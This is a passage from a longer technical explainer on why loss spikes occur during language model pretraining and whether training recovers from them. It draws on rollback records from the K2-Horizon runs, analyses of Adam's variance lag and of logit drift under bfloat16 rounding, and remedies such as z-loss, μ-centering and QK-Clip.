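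A high loss at one step doesn't prove that anything has happened to the weights, because each step's loss is measured on that step's batch. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. A batch like that can raise the loss even when nothing is wrong with the network, and the loss then falls again on the next normal batch. The same run had regular downward spikes where duplicate texts had ended up together. Some of the one-step episodes in the K2 counts may also be harmless effects of unusual batches.

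The K2 Team also found that the gradient's norm, or size, gives advance warning of a spike only in the last ten steps. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps ahead had no measurable effect on the odds, and the K2 Team suspected that the late rise might already be part of the spike. *SPAM* (2025) found that gradient spikes usually come before jumps in the loss in models of 60 and 70 million weights, but in most layers by only a step or two. That is too little time for an engineer to act, although the update rule can. The K2 runs clipped their gradients, scaling down any whose norm exceeded 1.0. In the largest model, clipping took effect on about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase and 0.5 percent in the second, but nobody knows how many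 spikes it prevented.

### What the largest K2-Horizon run recovered from

After a loss spike, a run can recover through its own updates, return to an earlier checkpoint, or fail permanently. Returning to a checkpoint discards the steps after it. The K2 Team therefore counted spikes on these erased branches separately from spikes on the accepted trajectory, the chain of segments that led to the finished model. The team counted any rewind of more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints, as a rollback.

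| Run | Steps | Episodes, accepted | Episodes, erased | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
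| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

In the 375B flagship, the 154 episodes on the accepted trajectory ended through ordinary updates. Half of those in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17. The largest peaked at about 950, and the run recovered from it without a rollback. If the fluctuations at that point were as large as in the one-step example, a z of 950 means a loss of around 12, roughly that of an untrained network.

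The other 222 episodes are on erased branches, and they make up 69 percent of all episodes in the first phase and 35 percent in the second. These percentages are not failure rates, because a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including small spikes that had already passed. The count also includes every replay, so a run that hit the same problem ten times could add ten episodes. Of the 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike.

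One of the erased branches contained a much wider spike. At step 84,114 the loss began to climb from about 0.9 and reached 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still higher than normal when the branch ended at step 84,547. By then it had fallen a long way from its peak, so it might have recovered fully with more time. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without a spike.

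### Stuck at step 199,500

Near the end of the first phase, restarting from the latest checkpoint stopped working. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. A network that gives every token equal probability would have a loss of 12.4, so the model must have been giving the correct tokens far less than an equal share. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

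After a rollback to step 196,000, the run got past the trouble spot, but new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last of these, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000. The K2 Team had deliberately let the monitoring program retry the same checkpoint indefinitely, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint itself is suspect.

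The loss at the checkpoint looked normal, but almost every continuation from it that got far enough ended in a spike. So a normal loss doesn't guarantee that the run is safe, because the weights and optimizer state may already be in a condition that leads to a spike. We can't tell from the record whether the run would have recovered from these spikes. In one attempt the loss passed 9 at step 199,540, and the run stopped three steps later.

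### The smaller models

The 3.7B model gives much better evidence of unaided recovery. Only one of its 226 spike episodes lies on an erased branch, so the record is almost complete, and we can say with some confidence that the loss nearly always recovered by itself. The 0.9B and 32B models come close, with 65 of 67 and 100 of 105 episodes on the accepted trajectory.

Size alone doesn't explain which runs needed help. The 7B model needed 43 rollbacks, the largest of which discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens. The 32B model needed only 13, although both models saw the same batches at every step. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, but had 226 and 33 episodes respectively. If bad data alone were responsible, the models in each pair should have spiked together and about equally often.

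Despite these differences, the loss curves of all four models have nearly the same shape once each is divided by its final level. This suggests that spikes have little effect on how the loss falls afterward. The comparison can't rule out a small permanent increase in loss, because dividing by the final level would hide it.

The learning rate may affect when spikes occur. K2-V2 lowered its learning rate gradually, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The 0.9B model also lowered its rate gradually, and 91 percent of its spikes came in the first 40 percent. The other K2-Horizon runs kept their peak learning rate throughout, and between 43 and 67 percent of their spikes came in that period, not far above the 40 percent that an even spread would give. After the main training, the flagship trained for another 57,000 steps on longer texts, mostly at a lower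 learning rate, and had only 12 accepted episodes and three rollbacks.

### How complete is an unaided recovery?

A training loss that returns to its old level is fairly weak evidence of recovery, and *BioMatrix* describes a stronger test. Its two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, started from already trained networks and continued training for about 36,400 steps. Most of the loss spikes came in the early and middle parts of the run, and all of them passed without intervention. The researchers took checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and measured their loss on data held out from training. The loss was essentially the same before and after, and later checkpoints continued to improve.

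This is good evidence that those spikes did no lasting damage to the loss, although the report gives no figures. But it only compares the loss before and after a spike. Without an identical run that didn't spike, we can't tell whether the spike set training back by a few hundred steps.

An older report, *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), also describes full recoveries. The loss spiked at step 15 and again when the engineers switched the run to longer texts. The second spike is useful evidence because the engineers imposed the disturbance from outside and the update rule corrected it, with no visible effect on the overall course of the loss.

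Wider spikes can do more harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which covers a family of models with up to about 300 billion weights, reports that narrow spikes, which last a few steps, hardly affected performance, while wide ones sometimes lowered test scores nearly to the level of random guessing. In the K2-V2 run, the K2 Team also kept training through narrow spikes and rolled the run back only after wide ones, because it had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

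A model's performance can also drop without a loss spike. In a later stage of training, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss showed nothing unusual. At the next checkpoint the K2 Team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. So a temporary drop in performance may not show up in the loss, and a loss that recovers after a spike doesn't prove that every ability has recovered.

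In some runs, even the loss does not recover. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes sudden, "irreversible" upward steps in the loss of a chemistry model called MIST. Training continued, but the loss did not come back down, much as Flint's satellite does not return to its old orbit after a push. The steps still occurred when the researchers reshuffled the data or used higher numerical precision. A much lower learning rate prevented them but left the model with a higher final loss. The researchers eventually avoided the steps by rearranging the network's layers and shortening the memory of Adam's average of squared gradients. These changes made a new run stable but did not repair a damaged one.

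There is solid evidence that training returns to low loss through its own updates after short spikes, in models from under a billion to hundreds of billions of weights. If low loss is the target, this is the kind of recovery that Flint's definition requires. The reports do not show that the run returned to the solution it would otherwise have reached, since none of them compared its weights or outputs with those of an otherwise identical, undisturbed run.

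### Runs that engineers rescued

The best-known early rescues come from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google described in 2022. Chowdhery and colleagues reported roughly 20 loss spikes during its training, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports dozens. The engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped some 200 to 500 batches, including those seen just before and during the spike. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches from a different state, no spike appeared. The spikes were apparently caused by particular batches in combination with a particular state of the run.

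Skipping data doesn't always work. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tried a similar remedy in training with low-precision numbers. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average, the program skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state, but the spikes came back later. The researchers concluded that the instability lay in the weights and the optimizer state, and that skipping batches did not fix the cause. Why spikes begin in large runs is still unsettled, and Farid lists it as an open problem.

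Meta's engineers had more trouble training OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that when the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint had to come from before a numerical safeguard had collapsed. The signals in the network's last layer also had to shrink after that point instead of growing without limit. Early in training, they tightened the gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they replaced AdamW with plain SGD, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. The 35 or more manual restarts they counted were due to hardware failures, not divergence.

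Engineers have automated some of this work in recent runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. Both are mixtures of experts, in which a small part of the network called the router sends each token to a few of many specialized blocks. Simple rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers found that the spikes always occurred alongside extreme values in the expert blocks, which the routing seemed to make worse. They wrote a program that responds to a spike with a short rollback, then has the router choose experts using slightly older weights for a time before normal training resumes. They also capped some of the signals inside the expert blocks throughout training.

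The method in *Every FLOP Counts* needs no rollback because it skips the update when it detects a spike, which keeps the disturbance from reaching the weights. It puts the skipped data back at random among later batches.

None of these rescues shows that the update rule can bring a badly disturbed network back. A rollback replaces the disturbed weights with earlier ones rather than repairing them. Its success shows that training from the earlier state could still go well, at least under the changed data or settings. As with Flint's ball and its robot helper, the recovery comes from the larger system, which here includes the monitor and the engineers.

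### What published loss curves leave out

Most reports show one loss curve, which usually traces only the path that led to the finished model. *K2-V2* states that its "clean" run was stitched together from the chain of checkpoints behind the final model. Its loss curve omits the erased regions, but its chart of when spikes occurred includes the erased spikes. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon flagship, the accepted trajectory contains only 83 of the 267 episodes.

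The monitor reacted to spikes that were both high and long, so those were the most likely to be missing from the curve. The remaining spikes therefore look shorter and easier to recover from than spikes in general, and their typical length of four steps is partly a result of the rollback policy. This bias is probably strongest in the runs with the most rollbacks, and it is negligible for the 3.7B model.

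A published loss curve can leave out divergences. *Memory^3* (2024) describes a model with 2.4 billion weights that its developers planned to train on 4 trillion tokens in each of two stages. Whenever the loss diverged badly, they restarted from the last checkpoint before the divergence with a lower learning rate, so the divergences do not appear in their plot, as the paper explains. At about 3.1 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate no longer helped, and the first stage ended. The second stage began from the latest checkpoint, which the developers thought might already have been close to diverging, and broke down permanently after about 120 billion tokens. They still fine-tuned the model and published it with good test scores. Without the explanation in the text, a reader could mistake the plotted curve for that of a normal run that had stopped early.

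Other failed runs probably go unreported, since developers mostly write about models they finished. The number of large runs that end this way is unknown.

Loss plots can hide spikes if they are smoothed or leave out steps. If a plot shows only every hundredth step, a four-step spike has a 4 percent chance of appearing in it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is more informative than most reports because it plots the loss at every step after the very beginning, without smoothing. Its plot shows a single isolated spike. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports no spikes during the training of a large language model and attributes this to how its engineers normalized the network's signals and set its starting weights. Because that run had no spikes, it doesn't test whether training can recover from one.

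The missing experiment is to keep training through a wide spike without intervening. The K2 Team came close to running it with the K2-Horizon spike at step 84,114, since the replay from step 82,001 covered the same steps without the spike. If the team had continued the disturbed run for a few thousand more steps, it could have compared the loss, behaviour and weights of the two runs. This would take a great deal of computing time on a model as large as the flagship, but fairly little on one the size of the 0.9B model.

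## Why are some loss spikes temporary and others permanent?

In a small model, researchers can let a spike run its course, measure quantities that engineers rarely track in a large run, and repeat the run with one thing changed. They have found two mechanisms that tend to have different outcomes. When Adam's running average of squared gradients falls too low, the loss can spike. The spike produces large gradients, which push the average back up, so such spikes usually pass. In the other mechanism, the outputs of a language model's last layer slowly drift towards values so large that the computer's number format can no longer represent the differences between them. The ordinary loss has no slope that would reverse this drift, so it can continue until the loss rises and stays high.

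### How Adam's steps grow too long

While the gradients are close to zero, every step multiplies v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, by β₂. The effective step size η/√v therefore grows by a factor of 1/√β₂ per step. With β₂ at 0.95, the value in the K2 runs, it grows about 1.7-fold in 20 steps and 13-fold in 100. With β₂ at 0.999, a common default, 13-fold growth takes about 5,100 steps. The weights may barely move during this time, since m, the running average of the gradients, is also close to zero. But stability depends on the effective step size and the curvature, not on how far the weights are moving, so even a tiny displacement starts to grow once the run passes the stability limit.

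Growing gradients eventually raise v and shorten the steps again, but there is a delay because v rises only when the squared gradient is larger than v. Take the loss θ²/2, whose gradient is θ, and leave out momentum. Each step then multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v, so θ grows in magnitude once η/√v exceeds 2. Suppose β₂ is 0.95 and θ is a thousandth of √v when the run reaches this limit. Then v keeps falling for another 18 steps while θ catches up with √v, and three steps later η/√v is back below 2. By that time θ is about 6,300 times as large as at the start, and the loss is about 40 million times as large. With β₂ at 0.999, v would keep falling for about 120 steps.

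*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* tested the full algorithm on the same parabola. With β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.99, the run crossed its limit at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845, and the loss recovered only after v began to rise. At every learning rate the researchers tried, the spike came when η/√v reached about 38, the limit for this curvature once momentum is included. Plain gradient descent converged smoothly. The parabola's curvature is the same everywhere, so changing curvature can't have caused these spikes. When the researchers shortened Adam's memory by setting β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, v followed the gradient closely and the run settled into small oscillations instead of spiking.

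They describe a spike in five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, and v decays with them.
3. The rescaled curvature passes the limit, and the swings grow until the loss jumps.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v.
5. The steps are short enough again, and the loss resumes its fall.

They proved that this cycle occurs on the parabola without momentum, under mild conditions on the starting point and β₂. They also proved that gradually lowering the learning rate doesn't keep the run within the limit if β₂ is close enough to 1.

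### When the loss starts to rise

Since a run can exceed its limit for a while without any increase in the loss, the predictor proposed in *Adaptive Preconditioners* uses the curvature along the current gradient g:

gᵀĤg / ‖g‖² > 2/η

Here Ĥ is the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. It includes the effect of momentum, which is why the limit is 2/η and not 38/η.

In a small network that learned to reproduce a sum of two sine waves, the largest rescaled curvature exceeded the limit at ten points in training, but the loss spiked at only seven of them, when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. In another small network, the largest rescaled curvature crossed the limit at step 179, and the curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the spike began. The original curvature had levelled off long before, while v was still shrinking. When the researchers raised ε, the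 small constant that Adam adds to √v, to 0.1 at step 184, the spike disappeared. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because raising ε limits the size of the steps without changing the loss function.

The researchers then trained a transformer with about 10 million weights, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in the affected layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂. Mini-batch noise made the predictor erratic, so they required it to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps, and the revised test matched all seven spikes. But the three steps include the one after the step being tested, so the test is more useful for explaining spikes than for forecasting them. In a language model with 187 million weights, the spike they examined fit the same explanation, and lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes.

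Lowering β₂ does not prevent every spike. The *K2-Horizon* flagship used a β₂ of 0.95 and still had hundreds of spike episodes. *Adaptive Preconditioners* acknowledges that the shape of the loss and the lag in v probably act together in large models, and that its curvature measurements are too expensive to extend far beyond 200 million weights.

Engineers can also cause a brief instability by changing the settings during a run. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting the batch size during training, reports spikes when the batch size and the learning rate increased together. All the spikes ended within a few steps without intervention. The paper attributes them to v, which still reflected the old gradients for a few steps. This explanation seems incomplete, because larger batches give less noisy gradients, so the old average should if anything have been too high and the steps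 too short. The sudden rise in the learning rate probably mattered more.

### One trigger, four outcomes

Adam's feedback restores a workable step size, but it doesn't put the weights back where they were. *Adaptive Preconditioners* includes an experiment on what happens next. The researchers trained a transformer on 1,800 short sequences, kept 200 more for testing, and found four kinds of spike:

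| Kind of spike | Training loss afterwards | Test loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Resumes its fall | Resumes its fall |
| Benign | Recovers | Falls quickly from a high level |
| Malignant | Continues to fall | Stops improving |
| Catastrophic | Does not recover | Does not recover |

The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit in all four cases, so the trigger did not determine the outcome. The researchers could not predict whether a spike would be temporary or permanent. They suggest that a spike may move the weights from one basin to another, which would explain why the new solution can be better or worse than the old one.

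The catastrophic spike took the run out of its basin of attraction whether the target is low training loss or good performance on new examples. The malignant spike did so only for the second target, and the training curve would not have shown it. Adam's lag can therefore cause permanent damage, even though its feedback makes a temporary spike more likely.

### A drift with no effect on the loss

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. It computes the logit zᵢ by multiplying the network's final internal signal h by a list of weights for that token, its output embedding. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

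pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradients stay the same. In exact arithmetic, therefore, shifting all of a model's logits equally so that they average 300 instead of zero makes the model no better or worse.

Plain gradient descent would not create such a shift. The gradient of the loss with respect to token i's output embedding is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Both the pᵢ and the yᵢ add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero and the average embedding does not change. Adam can move the average because it divides the gradients of different tokens by different amounts, which depend on how common each token is. For example, if the gradients for three tokens are 2, −1 and −1, and Adam divides them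 by 4, 1 and 1, they become 0.5, −1 and −1, which add up to −1.5. These small shifts can accumulate over many steps and move the average logit.

The drift becomes harmful because computers round. Most large runs do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight binary digits of precision. The gaps between the numbers it can represent widen as the numbers get larger:

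| Size of the number | Gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.008 |
| 128 to 256 | 1 |
| 256 to 512 | 2 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 |

If two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, the second is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the first. Adding 300 to both logits should not change this ratio. But bfloat16 cannot represent 301 and rounds it to 300, so the two tokens become equally probable. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax, but this cannot recover the difference already lost to rounding.

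*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example in which one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have logits of 128. Rounding the 128.5 down to 128 reduces that token's probability from 14.2 to 9.1 percent. An error of half a unit in a large logit can therefore substantially change the prediction and the gradient.

### Time-bomb spikes

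*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tested whether this rounding error can ruin a run. The researchers trained language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights, using learning rates far above normal to provoke instability. Their key comparisons used a peak rate of 0.1, about 700 times the K2 flagship's. They also trained for unusually long, giving models with 404 million weights 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size.

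Two of these 404-million-weight runs had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate rose steadily and never recovered, which the researchers call a time-bomb spike. That run's logits had been growing faster and faster while its loss still looked normal. Models with 28 million weights showed no serious deterioration when trained on 4 billion tokens, but they did when training was extended to 16 billion.

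To find out whether rounding was responsible, the researchers changed the precision of the last layer alone. One version used 32-bit numbers throughout that layer. Another, the usual mixed precision, stored the weights in 32 bits but multiplied them in bfloat16. The lowest-precision version also stored that layer's weights and optimizer state in bfloat16. The table gives the number of runs, out of five with different random seeds, that developed a time-bomb spike:

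| Precision of the last layer | Peak rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable. In the other versions, the rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. This is strong evidence that logit growth caused the failures through rounding error, at least in these models. The 32-bit runs might still have failed with longer training, because their logits were still growing when training ended.

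When the whole last layer used bfloat16, correcting the rounding errors in the loss calculation's softmax delayed the failures, but all five runs still failed. The correction can't recover differences between logits that were already lost in an earlier multiplication.

### Remedies for growing logits

The most common remedy is z-loss, which Google's engineers introduced with PaLM. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

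λ(log Z)², where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With λ at its usual 0.0001, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and every logit near 300, the penalty is about 9.7, several times the ordinary loss of a trained language model. The penalty creates a slope along the direction in which the ordinary loss is flat, so the same update rule now reverses the drift. Under Flint's definition, z-loss shrinks the target set by excluding solutions with huge logits, even though their ordinary loss is just as low.

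Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called μ-centering, which subtracts the average output embedding from each output embedding after every training step. Without weight decay, this changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients in exact arithmetic. Any benefit must then come from reducing numerical error, so the remedy also tests the rounding explanation.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared such remedies in models with 16 to 221 million weights at seven learning rates. They measured how far the final loss was above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. In the largest model, this average was 0.41 without protection, 0.11 with z-loss and 0.06 with μ-centering. It was 0.07 with soft-capping, which squeezes each logit z into a fixed range using 30 tanh(z/30). The difference between μ-centering and soft-capping is too small to rank them, since divergence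 depended partly on chance.

In *The Role of Quantization*, z-loss and μ-centering both prevented time-bomb spikes in all five runs at a learning rate of 0.1. Training the last layer with SGD and a long momentum average, and the rest with Adam, also prevented them. SGD does not change the average embedding because it does not rescale each token's gradient separately. All three remedies kept the rounding error small. But with bfloat16 throughout the last layer, the SGD version learned more slowly and finished with a noticeably higher loss than the other two.

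At still higher learning rates, training also failed for reasons other than large logits. In another set of 404-million-weight runs, both z-loss and μ-centering failed at a peak rate of 0.3, with final losses of about 6.6 and 7.1, while the SGD version reached 3.17. μ-centering holds the average logit at zero, so drift in that average cannot have been the whole cause of these failures.

### Are bad batches to blame?

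Some spikes start with unusual text, such as the repetitive passages behind two spikes in the Mellum2 run. To see how much the text matters, *The Role of Quantization* studied short, sudden spikes in models without the adjustable multipliers commonly used in the layers that normalize the network's signals.

A few tokens accounted for most of the height of each spike. In one case, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command". It gave the unrelated fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on that token was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7 and the highest logit to 95. Leaving the worst 0.2 percent of tokens out of training removed the visible spikes, but the model also learned less well.

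The network's condition mattered more than any particular text. Skipping high-loss batches only postponed the spikes, and the average logit soon began to swing again. In five pairs of runs with the same random seeds, all five runs without the adjustable multipliers spiked and none of the runs with them did, so the text was not enough to cause the spikes.

*Every FLOP Counts* likewise attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. This would explain why the batches that preceded PaLM's spikes were harmless when the engineers trained on them from another checkpoint, and why skipping data sometimes works. Skipping a bad batch may give the run time to leave a dangerous state if that state is temporary, but if a hidden variable is still growing, another batch will probably set off the next spike.

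### Growing attention scores

Transformers use a second kind of logit in their attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These logits are scores computed by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and a softmax converts them into attention weights. If the scores become very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token. *MERIT* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which training failed once the largest score passed about 10,000, and reports that this near-total concentration was typical in models approaching 8 billion parameters.

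Normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them fixed the problem in those models, because growth in their size no longer enlarged the scores. All the models in *The Role of Quantization* used this method, called QK-norm, so attention scores are unlikely to explain their spikes.

*Kimi K2* (2025), whose model is unrelated to the K2 Team's, describes another remedy. In a test model with 53 billion weights, trained with an optimizer called Muon, the largest score quickly passed 1,000. The Kimi Team then added a rule called QK-Clip. After each update, the rule checks the largest score in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel). If that score, S, exceeds a threshold τ, the basic form of the rule multiplies both the weights that produce the queries and the weights that produce the keys by √(τ/S). For example, if τ is 100 and S is 400,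 the rule halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100.

The full model, with 1.04 trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The scores stayed at the cap at first, but fell below it after about 30 percent of training, though the cap had not changed.

QK-Clip can itself cause damage. In early tests for *Motif 3* (2026), several heads shared the same key weights, and repeated clipping shrank those weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared QK-Clip with normalization in a model with 400 million weights and found that normalization gave lower scores and fewer large gradient spikes.

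### What large runs confirm

Of the proposed causes, growing attention scores have the best evidence from large runs. The Kimi Team measured these scores in a model with 53 billion weights, then successfully trained a trillion-weight model with a rule that limited them. It did not also train the larger model without the rule, so nobody knows how many spikes the rule prevented.

Growth in the output logits is also a problem in large models. Google's engineers identified it while training PaLM. But the evidence that growing logits lead to permanent failure through rounding error comes from small models trained at raised learning rates, and the precision comparison used only 28 million weights. *The Role of Quantization* warns that its findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise at normal learning rates in larger models. The safer of its two low-precision versions was the usual combination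 of 32-bit storage and bfloat16 multiplication, which the *K2-Horizon* flagship also used.

The direct curvature measurements for Adam's lag only cover models with up to 187 million weights, but researchers have seen parts of the pattern in larger models. *Adaptive Preconditioners* cites earlier work in which both the gradients and v in a network's early layers shrank almost to zero, then jumped when a large gradient arrived. The K2 Team mentions the lag as a suspected cause of spikes in general, but did not test whether it caused the team's own spikes.

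Engineers at Marin, an open-source language model project, saw unusually large weight updates before every loss spike while training a model with 32 billion weights. They tried clipping gradients more tightly, limiting the updates, and skipping steps with extreme losses or gradients, but none of these made much difference. After a later spike, the loss did not return to its previous level. The large updates fit the theory of Adam's lag, but they could have other causes.

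### A healthy loss and a nearby edge

How close a run is to the edge of its basin of attraction depends on more than its loss. Two runs can have the same loss and nearly the same predictions, while one is closer to the edge because it has much larger logits or a much smaller v. The number format also matters, since the same weights and optimizer state may be safe in 32-bit arithmetic but not in bfloat16.

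*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes this situation in a model that predicts values in data tables. Its engineers had added QK-norm but left some adjustable multipliers in the attention layers. The multipliers in one layer kept growing while the training loss stayed almost constant, and the gradient began to grow only later. The engineers removed those multipliers and applied weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, to the one that remained.

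The K2 flagship's checkpoint at step 199,500 may have been a similar case, since its loss was normal but training from it kept spiking. Nobody has published the logits or the values of v at that checkpoint, so we don't know which hidden variable, if any, was responsible.

This weakens the evidence from runs that appear to have recovered. A return to the old loss shows that the disturbance did not immediately push the run out of its basin, but the run may now be closer to the edge. A better test would compare the run's logits, attention scores and Adam averages with those of an undisturbed copy. To check for rounding error, engineers could periodically recompute the last layer's outputs in 32-bit arithmetic, as *The Role of Quantization* did, and compare them with the original outputs. In that paper, the gap between the two grew before the loss did.

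## Does training recover from damaged weights, pruning and restarts?

Researchers who deliberately damage a small network can train an undamaged copy alongside it, which engineers facing a loss spike seldom can. They can then measure how much the damage raises the loss, how many steps the network needs to return to its earlier loss, and how far it trails the copy once both have used the same total compute. The last measurement matters most because loss falls during training anyway, so a network can return to its earlier loss and still be behind the copy.

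The initial jump can be a very poor predictor of the final gap. Attention scores in a transformer depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, used this fact to disturb a network without changing its loss. Kim trained a language model with 123.8 million weights for 10,000 steps, cleared the optimizer state, and copied the checkpoint. One copy continued training unchanged for 5,000 steps. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices throughout another copy before continuing its training.

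At the restart, the two copies' losses differed by less than 0.0001. By the end, the unchanged copy had a perplexity of 20.84 and the rescaled one 24.62, averaged over seven random seeds. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so their final losses differed by about 0.17.

The rescaling did harm because Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount, however large the weight is. If a model's output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, lowering each by 0.01 reduces the output from 1 to 0.980. If the weights are instead 10 and 0.1, the output also starts at 1, but the same step reduces it to 9.99 × 0.09, or 0.899, because 0.01 is a tenth of the smaller weight.

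Kim's rescaling was extreme, with a factor that grew with depth to about 100 in the last of 24 layers. After the 5,000 steps, the query and key matrices still differed in size several hundredfold, so gradient steps had not undone the damage. When a program equalized the sizes of each pair at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards, the final perplexity came within 0.02 of the control's, but this repair was not part of the update rule. Ordinary training also produces imbalances, but much milder ones. In Pythia 410M, an open language model, the query and key matrices drifted apart in size by a factor of up to about six.

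### Noise in the weights

Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, gave the name iteration cost to the extra steps that a disturbed run needs, and derived an upper limit on it. Suppose that each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most c, a number below 1. If a run has a distance e still to go when noise of size δ hits its weights, then

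extra steps ≤ log(1 + δ/e) / log(1/c)

For the square-root program, c is about 0.984 near the root. Noise as large as the remaining error adds at most 43 steps, and noise a hundred times as large adds at most 286, so the delay grows slowly with the size of the noise. Noise of a given size causes a longer delay late in training, when the remaining error e is small. Noise can also shorten training, since it may happen to push the weights towards the solution.

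Qiao and colleagues checked the formula by running gradient descent on a loss with four variables, which took about 1,000 steps to converge without disturbance. They added random noise at step 500, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the formula's limit was tight. If noise is added at every step, then in the worst case the run never gets closer to the solution than c/(1 − c) times the size of the noise, or about 60 times in the square-root example.

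The formula assumes that steps from the disturbed state lead back towards the same solution, as they do on a convex loss. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that in a network, a large enough disturbance could push the weights into a different basin. So the formula gives how much extra training recovery takes within a basin, but not how large a disturbance would push the weights out of it.

The best-known use of weight noise in real networks is a remedy called shrink-and-perturb. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, were looking for a way to keep training a network as new data arrived. Continuing from the existing weights, known as warm-starting, gave worse results on new examples than training a fresh network on all the data. They therefore changed the weights before each new round of training:

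θ → λθ + γθ_init

Here θ_init is a fresh set of random starting weights, and λ and γ are numbers between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks the old weights towards zero and the second adds noise.

Shrinking a network's weights can leave its predicted classes unchanged. In a three-layer network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and no constant terms, halving every weight divides all the output scores by eight. The class with the highest score stays the same, but the network becomes less confident, so examples that it already fitted produce sizeable gradients again. Ash and Adams suggested that the method works because it evens out the gradients from old and new examples while preserving what the network has learned.

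They reported that shrink-and-perturb closed the gap to a fresh network, and according to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), it did even better than retraining from scratch. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found large improvements on every dataset, but shrink-and-perturb only narrowed the gap, even when combined with weight decay and artificially varied training images.

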